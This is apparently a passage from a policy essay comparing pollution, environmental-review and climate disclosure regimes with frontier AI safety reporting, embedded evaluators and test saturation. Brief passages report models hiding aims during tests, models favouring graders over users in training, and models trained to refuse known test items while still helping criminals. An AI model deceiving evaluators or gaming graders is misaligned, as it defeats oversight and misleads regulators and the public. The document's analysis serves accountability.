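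Reported emissions fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999. Supporters credit the publicity, but this is hard to prove because large plants all had to start reporting at once. Researchers therefore have no similar group that was exempt, and no figures from before the inventory. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and equipment that a plant installs to control one pollutant often captures others. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* used plant-level data to examine whether disclosure caused the reductions at oil refineries. She noted that the existing evidence came mainly from share prices. A fall in the share price shows that investors noticed the figures, but it doesn't show whether the plant became cleaner.

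### How accurate the pounds are

Some of the decline may be due to the reporting threshold rather than lower emissions. A plant that uses a chemical without making or processing it, such as a cleaning solvent, has to report only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. Suppose a plant uses 10,100 pounds of solvent, all of which evaporates. If it cuts use to 9,900 pounds, its actual emissions fall by 2%, but its reported emissions fall from 10,100 pounds to zero.

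In December 2006 the EPA let more plants use a short form, which names a chemical without giving an amount. It had proposed a limit of 5,000 pounds. *Toxics Release Inventory* (Logomasini, 2010), a paper from a think tank that opposes much regulation, cited EPA estimates that the change would save companies 165,000 hours of paperwork and keep 99% of releases on the long form. The environmental group EWG calculated in *Stolen Inventory* that 274 plants in California could stop giving details of 595,422 pounds a year. That averages about 2,200 pounds per plant, which hardly affects a national total but could matter a great deal to neighbors. Congress restored the old limit in 2009.

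Plants can estimate their releases instead of measuring them, for example by subtraction. Suppose a plant buys 100,000 pounds of a chemical, and its records show 92,000 pounds in its products and 5,000 in drums of waste. It reports that the other 3,000 pounds escaped into the air. If the products really contained 91,000 pounds, an error of about 1%, then 4,000 pounds escaped, a third more than the plant reported. A company can also report a lower figure by switching to another accepted estimation method, without changing anything at the plant.

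The EPA checks some reports and can fine plants that break the rules, but no independent auditor has to approve the figures. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, checked the inventory against readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large drops in reported emissions did not always coincide with similar drops in measured concentrations.

They also looked at the first digit of each reported figure. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, low first digits are much more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the proportion of numbers that start with the digit *d* as

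P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

In many sets of measurements, about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and less than 5% start with 9. Guessed numbers tend not to follow this pattern. If the monitors' readings for a chemical have more low first digits than high ones, the plants' reports should too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit the pattern, which suggests that plants were not reporting them accurately.

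Reporting can improve, however. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahran, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) used a change in regulation as a natural experiment and found that the lead figures had become more reliable. The inventory as a whole has since passed a Benford test. But the test cannot detect uniform underreporting, because the first digits would still follow Benford's law if every plant reported exactly half of what it released.

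### Why pounds are easier to standardize than probabilities

Readers of a pollution register can compare lead releases from a plant in Ohio and a plant in Texas because both plants report them in pounds. The reports cover releases that have already happened, and an inspector who doubts a figure can use the same instrument at both plants. Pounds don't measure harm, since some chemicals are thousands of times more toxic than others, but people who disagree about the harm can still use the same figures.

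The AI laws are mostly about harm that has not happened. To estimate the yearly chance that its model will contribute to a catastrophe, a developer has to make assumptions about how many people will try to misuse the model, how much it would help them and how often its safeguards would fail. A rival that makes different assumptions could arrive at an estimate ten times lower for an equally dangerous model, and no inspector could measure which is right.

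Experience would take far too long to settle the question. Suppose five developers each run one model for ten years, and each model really has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year. The probability that nothing happens is

0.999<sup>50</sup> ≈ 95%.

If the risk were ten times lower, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99.5%, so ten such years would barely help us choose between the two estimates. Even at the higher risk, it would take the five developers about 600 years to reach a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe.

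However, a developer can count some of the evidence behind its estimate, such as volunteers' scores on a biology task, successful attacks on a safeguard and incidents after a model's release. These have already happened, so a regulator could define them as precisely as the EPA defines a chemical release. The figures wouldn't give the probability of a catastrophe, just as pounds of a chemical released don't give the number of cancer cases, but readers could compare them.

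### Statements that come before the decision

The inventory is a public record of what a plant did last year, whereas an environmental impact statement has to appear while the government can still reject or change a project. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires a statement when a federal agency plans, approves or funds a project that would significantly affect the environment, even if the project is private. Most decisions need only a simpler review. According to Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, full statements account for about 1% of an estimated 50,000 decisions a year.

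The agency first announces that it will prepare a statement, then publishes a draft that compares the project with alternatives, including doing nothing, and invites public comments. The final statement includes the agency's replies, and the agency makes its decision at least 30 days later. The draft gives readers a chance to correct the evidence before anyone acts on it, and none of the frontier AI laws has an equivalent.

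An impact statement may cover wildlife, noise, traffic and water, which have no common unit. It is meant to let readers compare the alternatives for one project, not a railway in Utah with a bridge in Maine. The same agency assesses all the alternatives for the same document.

The law also lets an agency predict serious damage and approve the project anyway. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", in an opinion that the law firm Rieders Travis quotes in *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*. Opponents therefore have to challenge the procedure, usually by arguing in court that the statement left something out or didn't examine it closely enough. If they win, the court can cancel the approval or order the agency to do more work.

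Soon after NEPA passed, most statements on highways had fewer than 15 pages. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that oversees NEPA, counted the pages of 656 final statements for its report *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020). Without appendices, the statements averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. Appendices added another 1,042 pages on average, with a median of 423.

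Since 1978, the council's rules had called for statements to normally have fewer than 150 pages, or fewer than 300 for unusually complex projects. Only 7% of the statements had 150 pages or fewer, and 27% had 300 or fewer. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because the council counted tables of contents and other material that the limits didn't cover. Without that material, 19% of the 2018 statements met the lower limit and 51% met the higher one.

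Environmental impact statements now take less time to prepare. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), the median time from announcement to final statement was 3.2 years for 2010 to 2018, 2.8 years for 2019 to 2024, and 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024. The council prefers medians because a few extreme cases, including 15 statements that took more than 13 years, raise the average. A wait of 2.2 years may be tolerable for a bridge, but at the pace METR measured, AI time horizons would double about seven times in that period.

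### Did fear of lawsuits make them longer?

Like the furniture maker listing risk factors, officials have a reason to include too much: leaving out a topic might lose them a court case, while including an unnecessary one only adds pages. *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023) quotes an article in which Bennon and Wilson call this "litigation proofing". They consider it a key reason why statements on controversial projects can grow to thousands of pages. Courts tend to defer to agencies' substantive judgements, so on their account lawsuits target the process instead.

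How often agencies have to defend their reviews in court depends on which reviews a researcher counts:

| Researchers | Reviews counted | Share that led to a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | All NEPA decisions, 2001–2013 | 1 in 450, or about 0.2% |
| Bennon and Wilson | Major transport and energy projects that needed a full statement, 2010–2018 | 28% |
| Bennon and Wilson | Solar energy projects | Nearly two-thirds |

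The first figure comes from Ruple and Race's *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (2020), which concluded that critics may have overstated the burden of lawsuits. The others come from Bennon and Wilson's *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, which covers 355 projects.

Both can be right. Ruple and Race estimate that agencies complete about 51,300 reviews a year, so one lawsuit per 450 reviews would mean about 114 lawsuits a year. Agencies finish only about 240 final impact statements a year. Even if many of the lawsuits concerned smaller reviews, a lawsuit would still be a realistic prospect for anyone writing a full statement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* accepts Ruple and Race's data but argues that it generally supports reform.

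The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, a study of 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022, emphasizes the delays that lawsuits cause. Legal Planet, a blog by environmental law scholars, disputed the study's claim that litigation rates had risen. If agencies had made more decisions in those years, the number of appeals could have risen while the rate fell.

None of these figures shows that lawsuits made statements longer. The Council on Environmental Quality lists possible legal challenges as one of several factors, along with the complexity of the project and the number of agencies that share a statement, but it did not try to measure the effect of any of them. Public participation also adds pages. The average statement grew by 86 pages between the draft and the final version, and most such growth consists of comments and the agency's replies.

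Ruple and Race found that agencies that spent less time on their impact statements faced more lawsuits. The Forest Service, for example, worked faster than average and produced 21.7% of all statements, but attracted 30.8% of the lawsuits over them. Ruple and Race advise against strict page limits and deadlines because rushed statements might lead to more litigation. However, the pattern was not statistically significant, as it covered only a few agencies. Logging in national forests may also attract lawsuits no matter how long the agency spends on its statements.

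If the pattern is real, it also supports the other side's argument, because an agency that can avoid a lawsuit by being thorough has a good reason to write more, even if it doesn't expect to lose. Ruple and Race cite a finding that environmental groups win 35% of their NEPA cases in the lower federal courts, and few officials would want to risk a project on those odds. Fear of lawsuits probably did lengthen the statements on contested projects, although nobody has established by how much.

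### Page limits and the Utah railway

In 2023 Congress made the council's recommended limits law. The main text of a statement can be no longer than 150 pages, or 300 for a project of "extraordinary complexity", and the agency has two years to finish it. The National Law Review reported that in June 2026 the EPA proposed adding the same limits to its own procedures.

*NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) compared energy-related statements from before and after the change. The median length fell from 260 pages to 212. About a third of the newer statements met the 150-page limit, another third had between 150 and 300 pages, and 35% had more than 300. Many of these reviews had begun before the law passed, so compliance may improve. Zapatka and Landau counted every 500 words of main text as a page, so their medians can't be compared directly with the council's 447.

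They did not examine appendices, which don't count toward the page limits. Lawyers at Linklaters had warned in *US debt ceiling legislation includes first NEPA reform in over 50 years* that appendices might grow as a result. An agency could move 100 pages on water quality from the main text to an appendix and comply with the law without cutting anything. Some readers would still benefit from the shorter main document, but an opponent's lawyer would have just as much to read. A page limit also doesn't reduce the legal risk of leaving something out.

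The Supreme Court addressed that risk in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of north-eastern Utah, after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the approval, ruling that the board had not sufficiently examined the effects of drilling for more oil in Utah and refining it on the Gulf Coast.

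The justices unanimously reversed that ruling. Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that courts should give agencies "substantial deference" over what a statement covers and how detailed it is. An agency need not study separate projects it has no power over, such as oil wells. He complained that strict courts had "caused litigation-averse agencies to take ever more time" and write longer statements (Howe, *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review*). Three justices agreed with the result but objected that the majority relied on policy arguments. They thought the law itself settled the case because it did not allow the board to reject the railway over what its customers did with the oil.

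Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) disputes Kavanaugh's account of the problem, citing Ruple and Race's figures and surveys in which agencies won most cases. It also reads the decision narrowly, arguing that courts can still reject an unreasonable omission and that an agency with broader powers than the railway board's may still have to consider effects further away. If that reading prevails, cautious agencies will still have some reasons to write long statements. An agency that began a statement just after the ruling has until about mid-2027 to finish it, so it is too early to see how much effect the decision has had.

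### Climate risk in general terms

Investors are the main readers of climate reports, as they are of risk factors, and at first the reports had the same weaknesses. In February 2010 the SEC published guidance on how its existing disclosure rules applied to climate change. Companies had to consider four subjects: new laws, international agreements, indirect effects such as falling demand for carbon-intensive goods, and physical damage. The guidance did not introduce a standard form or require companies to report their emissions, and each company decided which climate risks were material.

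A company could meet these expectations with statements that almost any business could make, such as that severe weather might disrupt its operations and that new regulations might raise its costs. In *Climate-Related Risks* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some companies used generic language not tailored to their business and gave no figures. They also put the information in different parts of their annual reports, so investors had trouble comparing companies.

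The SEC did little to correct this. Between January 2014 and August 2017, its staff sent more than 41,000 comment letters on companies' filings, and only 14 dealt with climate disclosures. The staff also lacked the internal information companies had used to decide whether a risk was material. They might suspect that a company had played down the flood risk at a coastal refinery, but they could not see the company's own assessment without asking for it.

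Investors and regulators then tried a more detailed voluntary framework. An international body of financial regulators had set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, which in 2017 recommended that companies report on governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Companies could publicly declare their support for the recommendations, but nobody checked whether they followed them.

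Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2022), in *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, tested whether companies disclosed more after declaring this support. They trained a language model, ClimateBert, to identify which of the four subjects a passage addressed, and applied it to the reports of more than 800 supporters. Disclosure increased only slightly after companies declared their support, and they wrote more readily about governance and risk management than about strategy or metrics and targets. A company can describe its board's climate committee without revealing anything awkward, but if it publishes a target, critics can later check whether it was met.

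The researchers concluded that climate disclosure should be compulsory. Their evidence supports their criticism of voluntary reporting better than it supports a mandate, because companies gave generic text in response to the SEC's disclosure rules even though those rules were compulsory. If a mandate lets each company decide what to report, companies may still cherry-pick what they include each year.

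In a later study of 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020, the same four researchers used ClimateBert to separate precise climate commitments from vague ones. Companies that supported the voluntary framework tended to make more vague commitments, while companies that large investors had chosen for direct talks about their emissions made fewer. These companies may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that informed readers who ask follow-up questions can improve a report more than a public pledge does.

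### The UK's emissions figures

The UK took a narrower approach in 2013. It required listed companies incorporated there to state their annual greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes, along with a ratio such as tonnes per million pounds of revenue. After the first year they also had to give the previous year's figures.

In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) compared the change in the British companies' emissions after the rule with the change at other European companies that it didn't cover. This removes the effect of events that affected both groups, such as a recession. They found that the British companies reduced their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

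This is stronger evidence than the decline in the Toxics Release Inventory, because Downar and colleagues used data from the EU's carbon trading system, which already required plants to report their emissions and have an independent verifier check them. The data covered both groups before and after 2013, and companies could not produce the decline simply by changing what they put in their annual reports.

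The result is also slightly surprising, because investors could already have added up the emissions from a company's plants using public carbon trading data. The new rule put the total in the annual report, where directors had to approve it and investors were more likely to notice it. Presentation may therefore matter even when a report contains little new information. The UK also introduced a minimum carbon price for fuel used in power stations in 2013, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of disclosure among electricity producers.

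Readers still learn little about a company's own exposure to climate change from its emissions total. A software company with low emissions might keep all its servers on a flood plain. To report that risk, it would have to estimate the chance of a flood, the damage and the cost of being offline, and another company could make the same estimate in a different way. The UK rule dealt with emissions, the easiest quantity to define.

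### The EU's long list, shortened

The EU tried to standardize much more. Its 12 European Sustainability Reporting Standards, adopted in 2023, contain more than 1,000 data points on subjects from emissions and water to working conditions. A company reports on the subjects it considers material, and an auditor must provide limited assurance, a lighter check than the one for financial accounts. About 50,000 companies would eventually have had to report.

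The EU's standards cover 1,000 data points and involve an auditor, but they too are stricter about quantities than about predictions. Companies must state their emissions in tonnes, including those of their suppliers and customers. For the first few years, companies that found it impracticable to calculate their future losses from climate change could describe them in words instead.

The first companies published their reports in early 2025. On 26 February, when many reports were still unpublished, the European Commission proposed removing about 80% of companies from the rules to reduce costs and help European businesses compete. In April the EU gave companies that had not started reporting another two years. In December EFRAG, the body that drafts the standards, proposed cutting the mandatory data points by 61%. The final law, adopted in early 2026, limits the rules to companies with more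 than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover.

Some of these cuts could improve the reports. A company that no longer has to write about subjects of little interest to its readers has more time to report its emissions accurately, which the shorter standards still require. But almost no one had had time to use the reports when the EU proposed the cuts, and researchers could not yet tell which data points investors used and which ones companies filled with boilerplate. The EU therefore decided what to keep largely on the basis of reporting costs. It also dropped a plan to move to stricter audits later.

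## What separates informative reports from formulaic ones

A factory that reports its toluene emissions has to give a number of pounds, but a company can fill its risk factor section without revealing much about itself. Part of the reason is that chemicals are easier to count than business risks. The rules also differ, and five conditions seem to matter most:

- an agreed unit or test, so that every author reports the same thing;
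- a reader who can act on the report, for example by selling shares or going to court;
- a check by someone other than the author;
- a penalty for vagueness as well as for falsehood;
- a form that someone revises as practice changes.

| Regime | Agreed unit or test | Reader able to act | Outside check | Penalty for vagueness | Revised form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pollution register | Yes, pounds | Yes: press, neighbours, investors | Partial: the EPA checks some reports | Yes: a plant must enter a number | Yes |
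| UK emissions figures | Yes, tonnes | Yes: investors | Partial: verifiers check plants in the carbon trading system | Yes: a company must enter a number | Little need |
| US environmental impact statements | No | Yes: agencies and courts | Yes: public comments and lawsuits | Yes: a court can cancel an approval | Rarely |
| US risk factors | No | Yes: investors | Partial: SEC letters | Weak | Rarely |
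| EU training-data summaries | Partial | Yes: copyright owners, AI Office | Partial: the AI Office checks the form | Possible fines | Not yet |
| EU Model Report | No | Yes: AI Office | Partial: the AI Office can have a model tested | Possible: further requests, then fines | Partial: "state-of-the-art" tests change with practice |
| State transparency reports | No | Partial: attorneys general can seek penalties | Only in Illinois, from 2028 | Unclear | New York's office can add requirements |

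Reports under the two regimes with an agreed unit contain almost no boilerplate. Impact statements have no such unit, and officials have responded to the risk of being punished in court for a thin statement by writing longer ones. A penalty for vagueness therefore seems to work best when authors know how much is enough. Risk factors have keen readers but only a weak penalty for vagueness, and they grew longer and vaguer.

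Revising a form helps only if someone has learned from using it. The EU cut its sustainability standards before it had much chance to learn from their use.

This comparison suggests explanations but can't test them, because there are few cases, they differ in many other ways, and anyone choosing the conditions already knows how the older regimes turned out.

Of the AI rules, the EU's come closest to meeting the five conditions, mainly because of the AI Office's powers, though outsiders can't see how often it uses them on vague reports. The state reports don't fully meet any of the conditions today. New York's office could improve them by writing rules, and the Illinois audits will add an outside check. But no AI law has an agreed test yet.

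In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) rated AI rules by whether an independent party could check the safety claims they cover. SB 53 rated lowest of the seven they examined most closely, because checking its claims would take more access than outside evaluators usually had. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act rated higher, and Singapore's AI Verify, which turns each principle into tests and a questionnaire, rated highest. But they based the ratings on access agreements from 2024 and 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors work inside their offices.

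### What a vague sentence costs a developer

An invented example shows why a penalty for vagueness matters. A lawyer for the developer of Model K has to choose between the specific and the generic statement about its biology test. The specific one gives a regulator figures to dispute, so suppose it has a 5% chance of leading to a $1 million penalty. The generic one has a 0.5% chance. The expected costs are

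specific: 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000

generic: 0.005 × $1,000,000 = $5,000.

The lawyer can save the company $45,000 by choosing the sentence that tells readers less. Now suppose the regulator also penalizes vagueness, and the generic statement has a 10% chance of the same penalty for that reason:

generic: (0.005 + 0.10) × $1,000,000 = $105,000.

The specific statement is now cheaper, as it would be whenever the chance of a vague statement being penalized is above 4.5%. A regulator could therefore reverse the incentive by penalizing one vague statement in 20. Even that rate may be ambitious, given how seldom SEC staff wrote to companies about their climate disclosures.

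These sums are trivial to a large developer, since a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $50,000 in less than three minutes. Its reputation, customers and private lawsuits may matter far more, but they can give it reasons both for and against publishing specific results. If publishing the test result made the company 1 percentage point more likely to win a $20 million contract, the specific statement would be worth $200,000. But after an attack, victims might use the same result as evidence that the company knew about the danger. If this raised its chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit by 0.01 percentage points, the expected cost would be $100,000.

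The example therefore shows the direction of the legal incentive more reliably than it predicts what a company will do. Larger fines would give the law more influence. At the EU's maximum, which is $300 million for this company, the same 5% and 0.5% chances would have expected costs of $15 million and $1.5 million. A small penalty could also influence the company if the regulator publicized it and customers took notice.

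### The case for expecting boilerplate, and the case against

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that lawyers have a reason to remove precise promises, but some safety frameworks contained few to begin with. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

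Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for improving a company's own practices than for holding it to account. They also found that several companies measure their risks relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company looking worse than its rivals.

Developers also have reason to write for the least demanding reader, since one minimal public document could satisfy all three states. Companies may copy one another, especially where they can take text from METR's free example framework. Lawmakers in New York and Illinois also largely copied California's text. This fits Seth and Sankarapu's argument that commercial speed, competition between countries and the convenience of simple tests favour superficial evidence, and that once one law accepts such evidence, later laws are likely to do the same.

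By 2025, the companies had not adopted one another's best practices. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the strongest practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median company's score. If the frameworks had been nearly identical, the two figures would have been close. This assessment came before SB 53 took effect, so the frameworks may still converge.

Other observers are more hopeful. Brookings, a Washington think tank, sees SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into public accountability that others can monitor and enforce. It calls the required safety frameworks "standardized", although the act leaves much of their content to the companies. Ziosi and her co-authors expect the law to produce evidence for better policies later, if California also develops stronger ways to check what companies report.

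Several features of the AI industry favor informative reports. A few officials can read every developer's report in full, and many other readers are specialists who notice when a test is missing. The AI Office can request more information. Companies also compete for trust. When Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, although no law required it.

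Competition for trust has limits, however, because a company can gain some trust from a pledge before anyone sees what it will deliver. After OpenAI announced its program in November, safety researchers told NPR that it fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Boilerplate therefore seems more likely in developers' promises than in their test results. Competitors and specialists can compare published scores much more easily than promises to take "appropriate" action.

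### Checklists, shared tests and data fields

A reporting standard could define how much detail is enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for what developers should disclose about their tests of chemical and biological risk. Its three lead authors each built on an earlier checklist, using faults they had noticed in recent reports, then refined the standard after experts commented. A report gets 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 for the rest.

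Suppose a similar but much shorter checklist had four items: how the testers marked the answers, how they drew out the model's full ability, how well people did without the model, and what result would change the company's decision. The specific statement about Model K would get full points for the last two items. It would get half a point for marking, because it gives the number of questions and the average scores but not the marking method, and nothing for drawing out the model's ability. Its score would be

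(0.5 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 62.5%.

The generic statement would score zero. The specific one would miss some points, but the developer could earn them by adding a couple of sentences. The main attraction of a checklist is that it makes such gaps easy to fix. New York's office could require something similar without choosing any tests itself.

The standard also has to be practical for developers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared STREAM with three model reports from spring 2025, partly to find out which recommendations would be hard to follow. Even a perfect score on STREAM wouldn't make results from different tests comparable.

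Comparing developers' models requires a common test. A government institute could keep the questions secret, run them on every company's model with the same settings, and give the results to regulators or the public. The UK's AI Security Institute could build on the voluntary access it already has to some models before release.

METR tried a similar approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might pursue aims of their own. METR followed the same process for all four companies between 16 February and 16 March, and each company gave it access to its most capable internal models. This made the findings much easier to compare than those of reports written months apart by different authors. But the companies took part voluntarily, so a developer with worrying models could have stayed out.

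Shared tests also work better for some risks than for others. They can show that a model can help with a biology task, but not that it has no hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model hiding such aims during a test leaves the same record as one without them. They propose examining the model's internal activity as well, and cite research in which simple classifiers caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

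Deception may be rare, which would make most alarms false even at those rates. If 100 responses in 100,000 were deceptive, the classifiers would catch about 97 of them and wrongly flag 999 honest ones. Fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct, so someone would still have to investigate each one. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most outside evaluators don't have.

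Data fields are an easier remedy. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries, but a company could still put a vague paragraph in a data file. The format would help more if a regulator specified separate fields for the test's name and version, the number of attempts, whether safeguards were on, and the score. Software could then check that the other fields matched before comparing two scores. This would prevent mistakes like treating scores from the old and updated virology tests as equivalent, though the software couldn't verify that a company had entered the right score.

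### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Someone with access to the company's records could check the score. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun working with employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of the six evaluators, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

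A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work with the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe narrower arrangements than Anthropic's.

| Term | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
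| Length | Ongoing, according to its September pledge | Four months for Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | What each assessment needs |
| Redactions | Certain sensitive findings; METR can disclose that it made redactions | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

OpenAI also restricts what assessors may publish from conversations with its employees. Apollo Research can use such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. In September, OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors published them, according to *OpenAI sets out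 what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but a long one could leave the public with an outdated report.

Mowshowitz welcomes the program and considers the assessors credible, but says it doesn't give them the employee-level access Altman promised. Assessors who can see only agreed records may confirm that the company reported them accurately and still miss a problem elsewhere.

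An outside reviewer can check a report's evidence and run its own tests. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models automating research. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but not that the report had shown this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and coarse answer options, among other problems. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", an error that readers could not have found from the report alone. METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests.

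Anthropic's next public report, in August, said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

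The public statement was specific and may have been true, but it made a narrow margin look like a clear result. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. At the pace METR has measured, the best models' time horizons would have doubled in that time.

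Redactions can then hide the reasons for an assessor's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

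A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. On 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused and conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". She also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's findings, including that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy justified withholding the material from the public but not from legislators.

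Critics also question whether METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and the two organizations have close social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

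METR's reviews are some evidence against this view, since METR publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence and wording. But the concern about access remains, because a company can tolerate criticism for a year and then end the arrangement. The Illinois audits will be harder to avoid, because the law requires them.

Financial ties could also weaken evaluators' independence. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

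Without such a standard, two assessors could see different records and reach conclusions that readers can't compare. According to EconoTimes's summary, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

### When a fixed test stops working

Repeatable tests eventually become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. By early 2026, Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability were all close to saturation. The remaining evidence included the staff survey that METR criticized. If a law had required the old tests, Anthropic would have had to keep publishing scores that were barely informative, and readers might have wrongly concluded from stable scores that the risk wasn't changing.

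Suppose a regulator chose a set of software tasks, the hardest of which would take a skilled person 200 hours. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the best public models would go from 27-hour tasks to the hardest ones in

3.6 × log₂(200 / 27) ≈ 10 months.

New York's rules will take effect about a year and a half after the legislature first passed the RAISE Act. If that bill had specified a test, the test could have become useless before any company had to report a result.

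A fixed test can also become a target for training. Developers have reason to want low scores on a test of dangerous abilities. A company that knew the questions could train its model to refuse them, while leaving it willing to answer similar questions from a criminal. This could happen without a deliberate plan. Apollo Research reports that, in its work with OpenAI, models increasingly favoured what graders prefer over what users ask for as training progressed. Keeping the questions secret would make such training harder, but it would also make it harder for outside scientists to find faults in the test.

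Regulators could avoid some of these problems by putting the reporting details in the rules and letting an expert body replace the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* anticipates updates even to its own reporting standard as the science matures. When a test changes, developers could run the old and new versions on the same models for a while, so readers can see how the scores relate.

Even with that overlap, there would not always be a simple way to convert old scores into new ones. When Anthropic updated its virology test, one model's score fell and another's rose, so no single correction would work for both. Readers could still trust a large change between models, but not a difference of a few hundredths.
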